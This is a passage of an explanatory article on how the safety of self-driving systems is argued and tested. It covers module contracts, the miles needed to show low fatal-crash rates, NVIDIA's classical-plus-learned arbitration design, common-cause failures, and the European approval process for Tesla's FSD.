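The first factor is how often the later modules fail for that combination, which engineers measure by running them on data. P(z) is how common each type of scene is. The only unknown is P(l | z), so the inequality limits how often the earlier module may, for example, be both wrong and confident.

Suppose 10% of a predictor's forecasts are bad. The planner fails in 1% of cases with a good forecast, 2% with a bad forecast marked as uncertain, and 30% with a bad forecast marked as certain. If m is the share of bad forecasts marked as certain, the system fails in 1.1% + 2.8% × m of cases. To keep failures below 2%, the predictor must mark less than about 32% of its bad forecasts as certain. If the planner failed in only 10% of cases with a bad forecast marked as certain, the system would stay below 2% for any m. If the limit is 1%, better uncertainty estimates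 are not enough, because the system fails in 1.1% of cases even when m is zero, so engineers have to improve the forecasts or the planner.

### Contracts for a car and an aircraft

Deglurkar and colleagues tried this on a driving stack in which Trajectron++ forecasts the nearest vehicle's path for a planner and controller. For each of 12,452 nuScenes samples, they kept the forecast fixed, varied the uncertainty value given to the planner from 0 to 1, and measured how often the resulting plan's cost was too high.

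One planner kept further away from the other vehicle as uncertainty rose. This improved safety, measured by the closest distance to other vehicles, but worsened a broader driving score that also covered reaching the goal and staying in the lane. The predictor could therefore output high uncertainty often and still meet the safety limit, but not the limit on overall driving.

Another planner was meant to rely less on the forecast and more on staying in its lane as uncertainty rose. It generally did best when the uncertainty value, σ, was about 0.5, largely because it multiplies the collision cost by σ and the lane-keeping cost by 1/(1 − σ). The relative weight on avoiding collisions is therefore σ(1 − σ), which is highest at σ = 0.5 and zero at σ = 0. This means the planner gives collisions no weight when the predicted uncertainty is zero. Better calibration would not fix this, because the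 fault is in the planner's cost formula.

The other case study was a Boeing system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and a tracker combines the scores over time to decide whether the object exists. The simplest tracker turns each score into odds and multiplies them. Five scores of 0.8 give odds of 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1. If detections with that score are right only 60% of the time, the odds should be about 8 to 1, even assuming the errors are independent.

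In data from 12 landing scenarios, this tracker was the most sensitive to calibration errors in the detector. Two others, which used the mean and variance of recent scores, were less affected. How well calibrated a detector must be therefore depends on the tracker that uses its scores, so testing the detector alone cannot show whether its calibration is good enough.

### How much input error a system tolerates

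A second analysis changes the system's input by an amount ε and finds every ε for which the average cost stays below a limit. The system's tolerance is the share of the tested range that passes. Because each value takes a long time to test, Deglurkar and colleagues tested a few, fitted a statistical model to the results, and counted only the values that the model predicted with 90% confidence would pass.

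For the car, they changed the other vehicle's most recent acceleration and steering rate. The table gives costs multiplied by 100 and measured relative to a system that knew the other vehicle's true future. Lower costs are better.

| How the planner uses uncertainty | Source of uncertainty | Overall driving: tolerance, cost | Safety: tolerance, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | – | 9%, 1.44 | 4%, 0.46 |
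| Keeps away from the vehicle | Spread of the likeliest path | 0%, −0.76 | 4%, 0.38 |
| Keeps away from the vehicle | Doubt between manoeuvres | 8%, 2.90 | 7%, −2.63 |
| Keeps to its lane | Spread of the likeliest path | 100%, −0.49 | 0%, 7.77 |
| Keeps to its lane | Doubt between manoeuvres | 100%, −0.19 | 0%, 8.28 |

On each measure, at least one design that used uncertainty beat the baseline on both tolerance and cost, but no design did so on both measures. The lane-keeping planners passed the driving measure for every input error but the safety measure for none, so a developer who reported only one result could give a very misleading impression.

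Using uncertainty did not automatically make the runway system more robust. When the researchers made the images brighter or darker, the tracker that ignored confidence scores had the widest tolerance for both missed objects (93% of the range) and false ones (80%). The uncertainty-aware tracker that did best on misses reached 82% for missed objects and 17% for false ones, although it missed slightly fewer objects than the first tracker at normal brightness.

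Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each decision separately, as in an open-loop test, and that its estimates are only as reliable as the data. The dataset is also far too small to show that fatal crashes would be acceptably rare. Even if none of the 12,452 samples had failed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 4,000.

### Three hundred million miles

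That last figure comes from the same arithmetic that applies to road tests. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Showing that a system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. If one fatal crash happens during the test, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

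Tesla's *Article 39*, which makes the case for European approval, reports more than 793,000 test miles with FSD in eight European countries, without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. By the same formula, this record is compatible with one such collision every 264,000 miles. It provides almost no direct evidence about fatal crashes.

Tesla's North American customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD in 2025, or about 300 million miles every eight weeks. Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But these figures measure the system and a supervising driver together. Tesla says it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or scene complexity, and drivers may use FSD more when driving is easy. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says the American and European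 software versions are not directly comparable.

Developers can gather evidence in fewer miles by counting common events such as hard braking. If an event is 10,000 times as common as a fatal crash, testing its rate takes about 30,000 miles instead of 300 million. But the count is useful only if the event predicts crashes. Counting hard braking can miss dangerous failures, because a policy that never detects a cyclist may not brake at all. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that two of Tesla's measures, honking and indicator use, are poor signs of danger. They considered hard braking better, but said its relation to crash rates is not well established.

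### What an update does to the evidence

Test miles are evidence about the software version that drove them. Retraining an end-to-end policy to change one behavior can affect the rest of its driving, so strictly speaking, the mile count restarts after each retraining. If all of Tesla's North American FSD users had the same version for one month, they would cover about 160 million miles at the 2025 rate, roughly half of what the fatal-crash target requires.

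Developers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies because the new version drives much like the old one. They can support this by running both versions on the same recorded scenes and in closed-loop simulation. But those tests could easily miss a rare difference that matters for fatal crashes.

After a change, more of the earlier test evidence remains valid for a modular stack than for an end-to-end policy. If engineers replace only the planner, the detector's measured error rates still apply under the same conditions. The contract between the detector and the planner may no longer hold, because the new planner may respond differently to the same detector error. Engineers then have to recompute the requirement on the detector, and they still have to test the whole car for interactions they did not anticipate.

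### A conventional stack beside a learned one

Developers can also combine the two kinds of argument by letting a learned system drive while conventional software checks or replaces its plan. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, does this with Alpamayo, its family of driving models that write out their reasoning.

NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described the design at a Japanese industry event in September 2026, as reported in 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). A "classical stack" and a "reasoning stack" each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes pairing Alpamayo with independent safety checks. The largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, so NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car.

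The arrangement gives a regulator something specific to test. Engineers can feed the arbitration layer thousands of dangerous trajectories and count how many it accepts, without having to explain why the learned model produced them. But the layer's errors limit how safe the combination can be. Suppose the learned model plans something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the layer accepts one in ten of those plans. The car then follows a dangerous plan once in 100,000 hours, even if the conventional stack is perfect. A stricter layer would catch more of these plans, but it would also reject more good ones, so the conventional stack would drive more often.

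NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection lab where customers can check that they have integrated its safety components properly. These inspections are useful, but they cannot replace measurements of how often the arbitration layer chooses badly. The European projects that use NVIDIA's platform also provide little road experience so far. As of October 2026, none was running as a full commercial service, according to Potter in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

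### When both systems fail together

Like the two sensors that both do badly in heavy rain, two driving systems can fail for the same reason. Suppose each fails in one hour out of 10,000, and either can keep the car safe if the other fails. Independent failures would coincide only once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that a share β of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as glare on a shared camera or a kind of object that neither has learned to recognise. With p as the failure rate of each system,

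P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

Even if only 1% of failures have a common cause, both systems fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Pairing a modular stack with an end-to-end policy does not prevent this if they share cameras, a computer, a power supply, a map or gaps in their training data. For example, both of NVIDIA's stacks run on its in-car computing platform, although its safety design includes redundant hardware.

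It takes as much driving to show that two systems share few failures as it does to test the pair directly. To show with 95% confidence that β, the share of failures common to both, is below 0.1%, a developer needs to observe about 3,000 failures of one system, none of them shared by the other. If that system fails once per 10,000 hours, this takes about 30 million hours. Showing directly, at the same confidence, that the two systems fail together less than once in 10 million hours also takes about 30 million hours.

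Developers can also test both systems in glare, fog and spray, but this finds only the shared causes of failure that somebody thought to test.

### Do the rules favour an architecture?

UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that control the car while a person supervises. Tesla argues that FSD is incompatible with the regulation partly because a neural network chooses the car's path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which doesn't fit deterministic rules. But the five exemptions Tesla requested concern the car's behaviour, not how the network chooses a path. Two would let the car start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on motorways and one on other roads. The other three would let it start manoeuvres even after warning an inattentive driver, corner harder than the regulation allows, and sometimes exceed the detected speed limit.

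A modular stack that did the same things would need the same exemptions, so these rules do not favour modular design as such. Regulators can also put simple numerical limits on a learned system. In November 2026, RDW approved a change that lets FSD exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as existing requirements demand, according to Traficom, Finland's transport agency. One country can approve it provisionally before the member states vote on EU-wide approval. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, points out that a yes vote would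 also oblige the European Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. The evidence for one company's product could therefore affect the rules for every carmaker.

Cars that drive without supervision need separate rules. 日経ビジネス電子版 reports that UN Regulation 185 should take effect in 2027. Drafts of the UN rules for automated driving required a safety case, an audit of how the developer manages safety, and monitoring after approval. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, is also based on a safety case.

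Neither the UN drafts nor UL 4600 requires a modular stack or an end-to-end policy. The developer of a modular stack can probably support more of the safety argument with measurements of individual parts, while the developer of an end-to-end policy has to rely more on tests of the whole car and on separate checks.

### What the Dutch made public

RDW announced its approval of FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. Its later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the review. During more than 18 months of testing, RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with FSD, compared test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics.

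RDW has not published the results of these tests, its criteria for passing or its full reasoning. It told Reuters that releasing such details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets, according to *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026). Emails show that Tesla had pressed RDW for confidentiality since late 2024. Outsiders therefore know how much testing RDW did, but not how well the car performed.

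Tesla has published more of its own results. On fixed routes in six European cities, it ran over 230,000 tests of situations such as junctions and crossings, with no safety-critical events. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one such event in 77,000 tests. At roundabouts, the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests and failed about 77.

RDW bases its safety conclusion largely on strict monitoring of the driver. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" for this reason, and in June it called it "at least as safe". Either claim could be true even if the network would be unsafe on its own, so the approval is weak evidence about the safety of end-to-end driving without a supervisor.

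In June, RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents", a term it did not define. That distance is about 5% of what is needed to test the fatal-crash target. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, so the evidence should grow, but the public may not see it.

Reuters examined correspondence and found that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's review less intensive and had some success in shaping the test methods, according to its report, republished by Claims Journal. Five regulation experts who read the exchanges raised concerns about RDW's impartiality, while RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond what mandatory features such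 as automatic emergency braking provide. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and how RDW had considered NHTSA's investigation of the visibility monitor.

EU-wide approval of Tesla's system needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. As of 1 December 2026, a vote on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, was possible on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Seven other EU countries had approved it nationally by October. Reuters reported that regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch evaluation to decide how to vote.
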